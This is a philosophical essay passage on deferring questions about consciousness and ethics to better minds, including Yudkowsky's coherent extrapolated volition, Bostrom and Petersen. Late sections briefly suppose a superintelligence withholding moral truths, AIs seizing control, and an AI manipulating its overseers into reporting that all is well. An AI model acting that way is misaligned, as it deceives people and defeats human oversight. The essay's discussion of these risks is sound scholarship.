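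Chalmers would add that any new physical fact would also be about how things are arranged and how they change, and so would not help. Stoljar, discussing a related view of Bertrand Russell's, points out that it is unclear what counts as a fact about structure. For example, we know that fish are symmetrical, and this does not seem to be a fact only about causes or logic. He is right, but he gives no example of a fact that would account for consciousness as the slices account for circles. His hypothesis is plausible mainly because people have so often been ignorant of things that mattered.

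Stoljar's reason for caution about consciousness does not apply to everyday judgements of possibility. Someone could appeal to an unknown fact against any claim that something is possible. For example, an unknown fact about tables might mean that van Inwagen's could not have been two feet to the left. We can dismiss this because we have moved many tables and have no sign that we are missing anything. With consciousness we do have a sign, since nobody can explain how it is related to the brain.

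Another complaint is that ignorance is not a theory. Stoljar illustrates it with a man called Bill, who gathers an audience to hear his explanation of something and then announces that he has none. Stoljar replies that he claims only to show that the zombie argument gives us no good reason to think a physical explanation of consciousness impossible, not to explain consciousness himself. Unlike McGinn, he leaves open whether people will ever discover the missing facts.

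### Waiting for brain science

Brown, in *Deprioritizing the A Priori Arguments Against Physicalism* (2010), suggests leaving the question to scientists. He argues that for every scenario that seems to refute physicalism, there is an equally plausible one that seems to refute dualism. These scenarios cannot all be ideally conceivable, and he thinks only empirical research can tell us which are. He says we will no longer need an argument about zombies by the time we know enough to trust it.

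Even if neuroscientists found a brain state for every experience, dualists could say that special laws connect the two. The research would settle the matter only if it changed what we could conceive of, for example by letting someone who had never tasted chocolate work out what it tastes like from a description of a brain.

Chalmers describes a more manageable project in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018). Besides asking why brains produce experiences, we can ask why people think there is a problem about this, and why so many say zombies are conceivable. These statements are behaviour, so a theory of the brain should be able to explain them. A zombie version of Chalmers would write the same books for the same physical reasons.

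Such an explanation could weaken the evidence. Suppose a farmer is sure he has 17 sheep, and we discover that he would have been just as sure of 17 if he had 16 or 18. He may be right, but his confidence is no longer evidence that he has 17. Similarly, researchers might find that any brain that keeps track of its own states in a simplified way will be unable to connect those states with physics, whether or not the states are physical. That zombies seem conceivable would then be no evidence that they are possible.

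Chalmers accepts the project but not this conclusion. He thinks we are directly aware of our experiences, so our belief that we have them does not depend on an inference that the theory could undermine. This is a reasonable defence of the belief that we are conscious, but a weaker defence of the belief that zombies are possible, since nobody is directly aware of a zombie. A good explanation would also have to cover the philosophers who say they cannot conceive of zombies.

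The philosopher Gerald Massey complains that philosophers accept casual claims to have conceived of something as good evidence that it is possible. Rather than a delay, he wants them to adopt standards like those scientists have for thought experiments, based on a general theory of conceivability. Galileo's argument about falling bodies shows what this might involve. Suppose heavy stones fall faster than light ones, and we tie a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. Anyone can check each step, see which assumption causes the contradiction, and then test the conclusion by dropping stones. The drawn game of noughts and crosses would meet a similar standard, because we can check every line of play. The zombie argument would not meet it yet, because its critics and defenders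 cannot agree on what would count as checking it.

### Machines on the other side of a wall

McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, applies the strictest rule of all by allowing only scientific evidence on whether a machine could be conscious. He imagines an AI system that works on the same principles as today's but has all 14 features on a list that Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up in 2023 from scientific theories of consciousness. One of these features is a global workspace, a system that makes information available to many different processes at once. He argues that we should still have no opinion about whether the imagined system is conscious.

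McClelland's reason is that all our evidence about consciousness comes from living things. People counting basketball passes often fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit, and researchers can use such cases to test whether people are conscious of whatever reaches the workspace. But the results fit two hypotheses equally well. A workspace may be enough for consciousness in anything, or it may be enough only in a living brain. McClelland calls this obstacle an epistemic wall.

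Arguments from imagination do not settle whether a system made of chips could be conscious. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job, and finds it implausible that her consciousness would disappear during the process. McClelland answers, as other critics have, that if consciousness depends on living cells, it would disappear, and she would still say that nothing had changed.

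McClelland relies on conceivability himself when he says that a machine might have every feature on the list and feel nothing. But he uses it only to point out that our evidence does not rule out such a machine. He does not infer that the machine is metaphysically possible, so he does not break his own rule.

McClelland's placement of the wall between organisms and machines is harder to defend. He thinks we can cautiously extend what we learn from humans to chimpanzees and octopuses because they are organisms too. But experiments on humans do not rule out that consciousness requires a brain much like ours, which an octopus lacks. The neuroscientist Megan Peters, whose view he discusses, suggests that the evidence gradually weakens as creatures become less like us, while McClelland insists that machines differ in kind. The gradual view seems more plausible, though it would still leave us very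 unsure about machines. McClelland told the University of Cambridge that he believes his cat is conscious more because of common sense than science, and that common sense is no guide to machines because it evolved in a world without them.

McClelland describes himself as a "hard-ish" agnostic, because he sees no progress towards getting over the wall but does not claim to know that it is impossible. He says we need an explanation of why some processes come with experience at all. This may be asking too much. When astronomers discovered that Hesperus is Phosphorus, nobody had to explain why Hesperus came with Phosphorus. If pain is a brain process, there may likewise be nothing more to explain, and we could have the right answer without the explanation McClelland requires.

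In the meantime, he recommends not building machines whose states would feel good or bad if the machines were conscious. We can follow this advice without deciding whether any machine is conscious, as long as we can tell which states would be unpleasant.

### Emeralds and minds

All these proposals are meant to leave ordinary judgements intact, but it is not always clear which ones are ordinary. Hawke (2016), in *Can Modal Skepticism Defeat Humean Skepticism?*, defends van Inwagen's caution by arguing that it solves an old problem about learning from experience. Suppose a woman has seen many emeralds, all green, and has no other evidence about their colour. She has reason to believe that green emeralds are possible but, Hawke says, no reason to believe that yellow ones are. If she should take seriously only what she has reason to think possible, she can reasonably expect the next emerald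 to be green.

If we accept this, we have to suspend conceivability as evidence even about something as ordinary as the colour of a stone. Hawke could say that his example is artificial, and that a real jeweller would know that other gems come in several colours. But then she has some reason to think that yellow emeralds are possible, and she can no longer use his argument to decide what to expect.

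A better line separates things we understand well enough to notice an obstacle from things we do not. Few people wonder whether iron could be transparent, but chemists may be able to say. Nobody can say how the brain produces the taste of chocolate, even though people taste it every day. On this view, we can lift the suspension one question at a time, as we learn more about the things involved.

We can still accept some claims about superior minds. Whatever exists is possible, as van Inwagen agrees, so AlphaZero's games are enough to show that judgement in chess can be better than any human's. But we should suspend judgement about whether there could be a mind with concepts that no human could learn, because we know so little about how such a mind would work.

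We should then be equally cautious about denying it. Someone who cannot imagine how a mind with such concepts would think, and concludes that no mind could have them, is reasoning like the children who ruled out the alligator.

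## Waiting for better minds

In *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, Walker proposes that if we cannot find out by thinking whether a mind could have concepts beyond our own, we could try to make such a mind. He quotes Hilary Putnam, who called for a moratorium on theories about what is ultimately real but declined to guess what another Renaissance might bring. Walker replies that we are even less able to guess what a change in our biology would bring, and that we may soon be able to make such a change.

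### Making better philosophers

Philosophers have traditionally hoped to find the complete truth about the universe, and Walker doubts that a species shaped by natural selection is equipped to do so. On his reading, Davidson denies any gap between our ambitions and our abilities. Pragmatists admit the gap and recommend more modest ambitions, while Nagel keeps the old ambitions and accepts that we will mostly fail. Walker suggests keeping the ambitions and improving the philosophers, a position he calls inflationism.

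His main example is a proposal to engineer a primate with a brain volume of 2,200 cubic centimetres. Human brains have a volume of about 1,300, and he estimates that an ape of our size would have about 400. He hypothesises that this primate would exceed us in intelligence by as much as we exceed chimpanzees, and that it could think about aspects of the universe as far beyond us as the ones we think about are beyond chimpanzees.

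The figure of 2,200 adds to our brain volume the same 900 that separates us from the ape. Keeping the proportion instead would give over 4,000, since our brains are more than three times the size of the ape's. Nobody knows which comparison matters, if either does. Walker admits that we have no scale for measuring intelligence across species and that a brain's structure may matter more than its size. He suggests starting with rats. He also mentions computers and selective breeding as ways to get better thinkers, so his proposal does not depend on the facts about brains.

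Walker has two reasons for wanting an experiment instead of more argument. One is that, as Rescher also observes, we cannot give examples of what lies beyond our own minds. The Greek philosopher Heraclitus said that the wisest human is to a god as an ape is to a human, but only the god could say what the human is missing.

The other reason is that a merely possible mind is no use to anyone. Walker thinks a pragmatist would only laugh if told that somebody completes philosophy in some possible world. Walker says inflationism is finished if we cannot create higher intelligences.

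Walker is also suspicious of attempts to predict what superior minds could do. One writer argued that a brain the size of Jupiter would think slowly in some respects, because signals inside it could not travel faster than light. Walker answers that such a mind might be as amused by our belief in that limit as we are by Lord Kelvin's claim that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to Walker. If we cannot trust our physics when we think about such minds, we have no better reason to trust the biology that suggests larger brains would produce them.

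An experiment would avoid the dispute about conceivability, since whatever exists is possible. But Walker's first hypothesis is easier to test than his second. To test the first, we could give the new creature problems with answers we can check, and AI has already passed a test of this kind by helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. To test the second, we would have to find out whether the creature was thinking about something beyond us. We would have good evidence if its knowledge let it build a machine that worked, but we could not check its claim that zombies are impossible if we could never follow its reasons.

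A failed experiment would also prove little, because if the primate with the larger brain were no cleverer than we are, someone could say the engineers had enlarged the wrong part.

### Monkeys, languages and hyperlanguages

Walker uses the same comparison with animals against Davidson, who argued that we cannot make sense of a language we could never translate. Vervet monkeys make different alarm calls for different predators. The leopard call makes them run into the trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them stand on their hind legs and look into the grass. These calls carry information, even though they are not a language by Davidson's standard, since nobody could translate quantum physics into them.

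Walker suggests that superior minds might communicate in a "hyperlanguage", as far beyond our languages as our languages are beyond the monkeys' calls. Even if Davidson is right that people can translate any language into any other, minds with a hyperlanguage would still have thoughts we could not express.

This shows that a conclusion about languages need not apply to every way of thinking, but we learn almost nothing about hyperlanguages from it. We understand how language goes beyond alarm calls because we can use both. For the next step, we have only the word "hyperlanguage". Walker could agree, because he claims to have shown only that Davidson has not ruled out hyperlanguages, not that they are possible.

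In his earlier thesis, *Becoming Gods*, Walker (1994) argues that if we are to complete philosophy, we must try to create a new species of philosophers. His reasons are that completing philosophy requires philosophers to become as godlike as possible, and that they will not become so unless we try to create such a species. He does not say that we should try, because he leaves open whether completing philosophy is worth it. He adds that the new beings would also have to decide between rival ideas of what philosophy is. We would therefore be asking them for both the answers and the standard for judging those answers.

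### Mysteries for dogs and for people

Torres (2014), in *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, builds on Walker's proposal. Science has advanced enormously, while philosophers have made little progress on causation, knowledge or consciousness. Torres suggests that the answers may be quite simple but require concepts that human brains cannot form. Torres distinguishes two kinds of this "cognitive closure". In the first, a mind can ask a question but cannot answer it, which may be the human situation with consciousness. In the second, a mind cannot even ask the question and so does not know that it is missing anything, as when a dog cannot ask what a palindrome is.

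On this view, a question is a mystery only to certain kinds of mind, such as a dog's or a human's, and another kind might find it easy. Torres therefore thinks that creating a superintelligence, a mind far better than any human's, may be the only way to make progress on some questions.

The lack of progress is weak evidence that humans are closed to the answers, for the same reasons that McGinn's argument about consciousness was weak.

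Torres also describes a more modest superintelligence that has no new kinds of thought but remembers everything people have discovered. Each person now knows only a tiny part of what humanity knows, and nobody can see how all the parts fit together, but this mind could. Its help would be easier to use because it would reason with our concepts and could show us the connections it found.

The stronger kind of superintelligence might solve a mystery in a way we couldn't understand. A vet knows why a dog needs an injection, and the dog gets better without understanding why. People could benefit in the same way from a mind that told them which medicine to take or which law to pass. But someone who wanted to understand how the brain produces experience would be no better off after hearing that a superior mind understood it. Waiting for better minds is therefore a more promising plan for deciding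 what to do than for satisfying our curiosity.

### What Fred would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky asks what goal we should give to an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. His answer is to have it work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, so the better judge in his proposal is an improved version of ourselves.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

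Extrapolating Fred's volition means predicting what he would want after several kinds of improvement:

- **Knowing more.** He would know which box holds the diamond.
- **Thinking faster.** He would see simpler ways of getting what he wants. Yudkowsky uses this phrase to cover thinking more intelligently too.
- **Being more the person he wishes he were.** Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve out of hatred, but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The murder is then not part of his volition.
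- **Having grown up further with other people.** Fred would have developed his views by living and arguing with others, not alone in a padded cell.

The AI would do this for everyone and act only where the results agree strongly enough. Unlike in a simple vote, a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might prevail over a confused, half-hearted one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky has three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would agree with a short-distance result as soon as he heard the explanation, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

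Yudkowsky wants the AI to be much more willing to obey a distant volition that forbids something than one that demands something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

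The procedure is meant only as a starting point. Humanity's volition might first choose a different procedure, which the AI should then use instead.

### Why the question of what to want comes second

Yudkowsky warns readers against spending their time on what goals the AI should have. He divides the work into three problems and thinks the easiest, in theory, is making an AI keep a precisely specified goal while it rewrites its own program. Choosing something good for it to do is harder. The hardest is designing a framework that gives the AI the goal its programmers meant it to have, so that it does not wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, may learn a goal that it can best achieve by covering the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

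He puts the technical problems first because, until somebody solves them, the designers' intentions will have no effect on what happens. The result would be smiling faces whether they chose a wise goal or a foolish one. He compares arguing about the goal to planning the victory party before the revolution, and says people do it because it is the easiest part to argue about. To discourage them, he made members of his mailing list donate $10 to his institute for 48 hours' permission to speculate about what humanity's volition would be.

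He thinks the choice of goal matters, since a project that solved every technical problem could still fail by choosing badly. He wants to postpone the moral questions until a machine can help with them, but the technical questions, which are also hard, have to be answered before there is a machine. Some of these are philosophical too, such as the Löbian obstacle, which arose from work on how a machine could trust the machines it designs.

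### Bostrom on deferring to a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general case for relying on such a mind. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2006), he writes that to the extent that ethics is "a cognitive pursuit", a superintelligence could easily surpass people at moral thinking. In a later book he proposes the rule, as stated in EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, that we should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

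The rule has two gaps. First, someone can be right more often than we are and still not be worth relying on, as the forecaster who overstated the chance of rain showed. The condition that Dorst and colleagues call Value is stricter. Second, the rule concerns what the superintelligence believes, but we would have only what it told us. Bostrom himself says that its designers would choose its motives. If they chose badly, it might know the truth about some moral question and have no interest in telling us.

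In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) therefore also considers how to choose a superintelligent machine's motives when "we may not know what we truly want". He recommends indirect normativity, which means giving the machine a way to find the right values instead of a list of them. Yudkowsky's proposal is one example. Another is to tell the machine to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is.

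If there are no moral truths, a machine that tries to do what is morally right has nothing to discover, but Yudkowsky's machine could still find out what people would want if they knew more. If there are moral truths that most people would miss even then, the first machine might act rightly while Yudkowsky's acted on most people's mistake.

### Would a superintelligence work out ethics anyway?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence might become ethical even if nobody gave it a moral goal. Replying to Bostrom, he considers a machine whose makers want only paperclips:

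1. Even this goal is too complicated to write out in full. Do staples count? Do clips 20 nanometres long, which could never hold paper?
2. So the machine has to learn what its goal is.
3. To learn it, the machine must look for the version of the goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
4. Its goal has to fit with the goals of its future selves. Since it can copy and alter itself, it will find no sharp line between a future self and another machine that continues its work.
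5. For the same reason, it will find no sharp line between its own goals and those of the people who made it, or between theirs and everybody else's.
6. So it will look for a goal that fits with everyone's goals, and reasoning in this way is plausibly just ethical reasoning.

Step 3 is Petersen's answer to a puzzle he traces to David Hume. If a machine changes its ultimate goal for a reason, that reason seems to have been its real goal all along, but if it changes the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. Yet when Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, we think he has learned something about what to want. Petersen says that making one's beliefs and aims fit together is enough to guide such learning, and is not itself a further goal.

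The weakest step is the inference from no sharp line to no important difference. There is no sharp line between day and night, but noon is still very different from midnight. A machine could recognise that no sharp line separates its goals from those of its makers and still give far more weight to its own. It could also know exactly why people want paperclips without wanting what they want. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's related worry that a perfectly consistent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering.

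Petersen gives his conclusion only about a 30% chance, which is roughly the chance that six independent claims are all true if each is 82% likely. He also allows for an exception in which the makers specify the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip. The goal might then be simple enough that the machine had nothing left to learn, and people would be in serious trouble.

If Petersen is right, we could postpone moral questions without designing a procedure like Yudkowsky's. But a 70% chance that Petersen is wrong is too high for anyone to rely on this.

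### Machines that write philosophy

By 2026 people could ask AI systems to do philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog judges that current models do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. The author thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and a higher chance that they could build ones that get closer to those answers than humans do.

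According to one argument, machines might become better than humans at philosophy because natural selection never favoured our ancestors for being right about it. Natural selection gave them a general ability to reason, and philosophical knowledge was a by-product. Machines that people deliberately train to reason well might do better. The argument assumes that humans have philosophical knowledge. Someone who thinks philosophers have only learned to defend their opinions skilfully will expect machines to become even more skilful at defending opinions.

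Others doubt that machines are close. A reader commenting on *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) objected to the claim that human experts "think differently and better" than language models. The reader suggested that brains may also work partly by predicting what comes next, and had found that newer models often grasp what a writer was trying to say. Neither point shows that the models judge well, since someone can understand a muddled argument and still be unable to tell whether its conclusion is true.

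The *AI philosophy competition*, announced in 2026, should give better evidence. Entrants had until 31 October to submit AI-generated essays, with a report on how they produced them. Chalmers and other philosophers will judge the essays, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January. The judges can tell us whether a machine argues as well as a good philosopher, but they disagree about many of the questions, so a prize will not show that the winning essay is right.

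In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects that advanced AIs will eventually be able to do philosophy well. He is more worried about whether they will be disposed to do it in ways we would endorse. Philosophers often have to extend a familiar idea to unfamiliar cases, for example when they ask whether the reasons against harming people also apply to experiments on pigs. Carlsmith suspects that for some ideas there is no objectively correct extension, only the one people would accept on reflection. If he is right, an AI could reason flawlessly and still reach conclusions that no human would accept, however long they thought.

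So what counts as a better judge depends on the question. A machine that reasons unlike us may be more likely to be right about questions whose answers don't depend on us, such as whether zombies are possible. But if Carlsmith's suspicion is correct, a machine that reasons too differently from us would be answering a different question when we ask it something like the question about pigs.

### Choosing the judge

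Anyone who leaves a question to a better mind must first decide which mind is better, using only their present judgement. A reader raised a version of this problem with Yudkowsky, suggesting that a few people might already want what most humans would want once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky asked how a machine could know who was wise without looking at somebody's judgement of wisdom. He illustrated the circularity with an invented word: "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier."

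His solution is to start with improvements we can describe without mentioning wisdom. The machine works out what Fred would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster. It can then work out what a Fred who was wiser in that sense would mean by it, and so on, tracking how far it has gone from the original.

This avoids the circle in simple cases, such as the two boxes. But when the order in which Fred learns things matters, it is less clear what he would think if he "knew more". Suppose that if he heard the case for eating meat first, he would be convinced and would find the case against it feeble, but if he heard the case against it first, he would become a vegetarian. Both versions of Fred know the same arguments, so to choose between them we need to know which order is fairer, and that itself takes good judgement. Yudkowsky would count this as spread and leave the question undecided,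 which is sensible but gives us no answer.

We often choose people whose judgement is better than ours. A patient who knows no medicine can pick a good surgeon by asking how many of the surgeon's patients recovered. According to Bentham's Bulldog, Carl Shulman has proposed something similar for philosophy. People would build many superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways, some giving more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. After testing the AIs on questions in mathematics, science and forecasting whose answers we can check, people would put the philosophical questions to whichever did best.

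The tests would remove bad reasoners but might leave more than one good one. If we started with 100 ways of reasoning, five might do equally well on everything we can check. If three of those implied that zombies are possible and two implied that they are not, we still would not know which to believe. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that success on moral questions may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and a record in physics would not show who has them.

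Another proposal in the same post relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers would grade AIs' reasoning on its quality, whether or not they agreed with it, and use the grades to train AIs that reason somewhat better than the philosophers do. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. If several such series independently reached the same conclusion, that would be evidence for it.

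It would be good evidence only if the series were independent. AIs that learned from the same human writings may share our mistakes, just as students who learned from the same textbook may all repeat its misprint. Graders may also reward arguments that merely look good. A weak chess player who overrates another player soon sees him lose, but philosophers have no comparable way to find out that they have graded badly.

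Having to choose a judge limits the plan without making it impossible. The plan works best for questions where we could have checked some of the answers ourselves, and worst for the questions that made people want a better judge.

### Disagreement, and becoming someone else

Improved versions of people might not agree with each other, but Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect more agreement than we see now. Many disputes depend on factual mistakes that would disappear if everyone knew more. He also observes that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a conflict hates the other, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up.

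If the improved people still disagree, he wants the machine to conclude that humanity does not want anything in particular and shut down safely, rather than force an answer. He would let the programmers try a few other reasonable ways of extrapolating, but not keep going until they found one they liked.

This reply keeps the machine from inventing a consensus, but it offers minorities little reassurance. Yudkowsky admits that a selfish 80% of humanity really might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this by writing in a list of rights, because he thinks that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong. Instead he suggests that someone might look at the predicted outcome, with the power to switch the machine off but not to change anything else. That person might make mistakes too. Yudkowsky points out that many people in 1800 would have been horrified by America in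 2000, partly because of things we rightly regard as progress.

Carlsmith doubts that there is a privileged point of agreement for all humans to reach, since people may differ in how they would reflect as well as in what they value now. If they do, whoever builds the machine has to decide whose way of reflecting it should follow.

The other danger is that the improved people agree but are no longer us. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could say how to program an AI. Yudkowsky wonders whether the present Fred would recognise the person he had become. With enough changes, we might end up consulting something "too powerful and alien" for anyone alive today to understand.

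Yudkowsky answers by limiting how far the machine's conclusions can be from what people now believe. He says he could imagine handing the world over to a volition he couldn't comprehend, but he would want to understand the reason for doing so. For most purposes, he thinks the machine should stop at conclusions that people could come to accept after long education and argument.

This is a good safeguard, but it gives up much of what Walker and Torres hoped for. They wanted minds that could answer questions no human could, and usually no amount of education would bring us to accept those answers for ourselves. A machine whose judgement stays close to ours can correct our mistakes. One that goes further may know more, but we have less reason to regard it as speaking for us.

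### Questions that cannot wait

Some questions need an answer before the better judge exists, and the clearest example is whether to create superior minds at all. We cannot leave this decision to the new minds, because they will exist only if we have already decided to create them. Walker recognises the danger that they might turn on us, and says philosophers have a duty to discuss what to do.

Consciousness is another case. To predict what people would want, Yudkowsky's machine might have to model them in such detail that the models were themselves people. He replies that we can imagine our friends without creating new people in our heads, and that rough models may be good enough. But he worries that a machine forbidden to run conscious models may be unable to work out what people would decide about which models are conscious. He had no solution in 2004 and told readers to ask him again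 in a year.

Bentham's Bulldog faces the opposite problem. Perhaps only a conscious mind can understand what is bad about pain, or solve some of the puzzles about consciousness. If so, the post suggests, we should have conscious AIs think about these questions. But we would first need to know which AIs are conscious, which is what the people who wanted to wait for a better judge hoped to learn from it.

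Defenders of waiting can say that we need only a provisional answer. Someone who does not know whether detailed models are conscious can avoid making them, much as McClelland recommends not building machines that might suffer. Yudkowsky reasons similarly in choosing to extrapolate humanity as a whole instead of giving each person their own wish. He argues that a collective procedure could later let everyone go their own way, but people who had already done so could not restore the collective procedure.

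In an interview (Wiblin, 2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill similarly advises against aiming directly at the best possible future, because we know too little about it. He warns that if we made today's best guesses permanent, we might be unable to correct their mistakes. Carlsmith also thinks that people do not need to solve all of ethics now, or even know how they will eventually solve it. In his view, they can first build AIs that follow instructions and do not try to seize control, and then use them to work on the subtler questions.

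But he thinks one subtle question cannot wait, which is when influencing somebody counts as manipulation. Brainwashing is an obvious case, and emotional rhetoric is a less obvious one. A very capable AI might be able to predict how a person would respond to each wording of a question. If one wording would get a yes and another a no, the AI cannot settle what counts as manipulation by asking the person, because its choice of wording would determine the answer.

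Provisional answers help less here. We can later relax a rule about detailed models that turns out to be too strict. But if we build an AI with a mistaken idea of manipulation, it may influence the people who are supposed to notice the mistake, so that they report that everything is going well.
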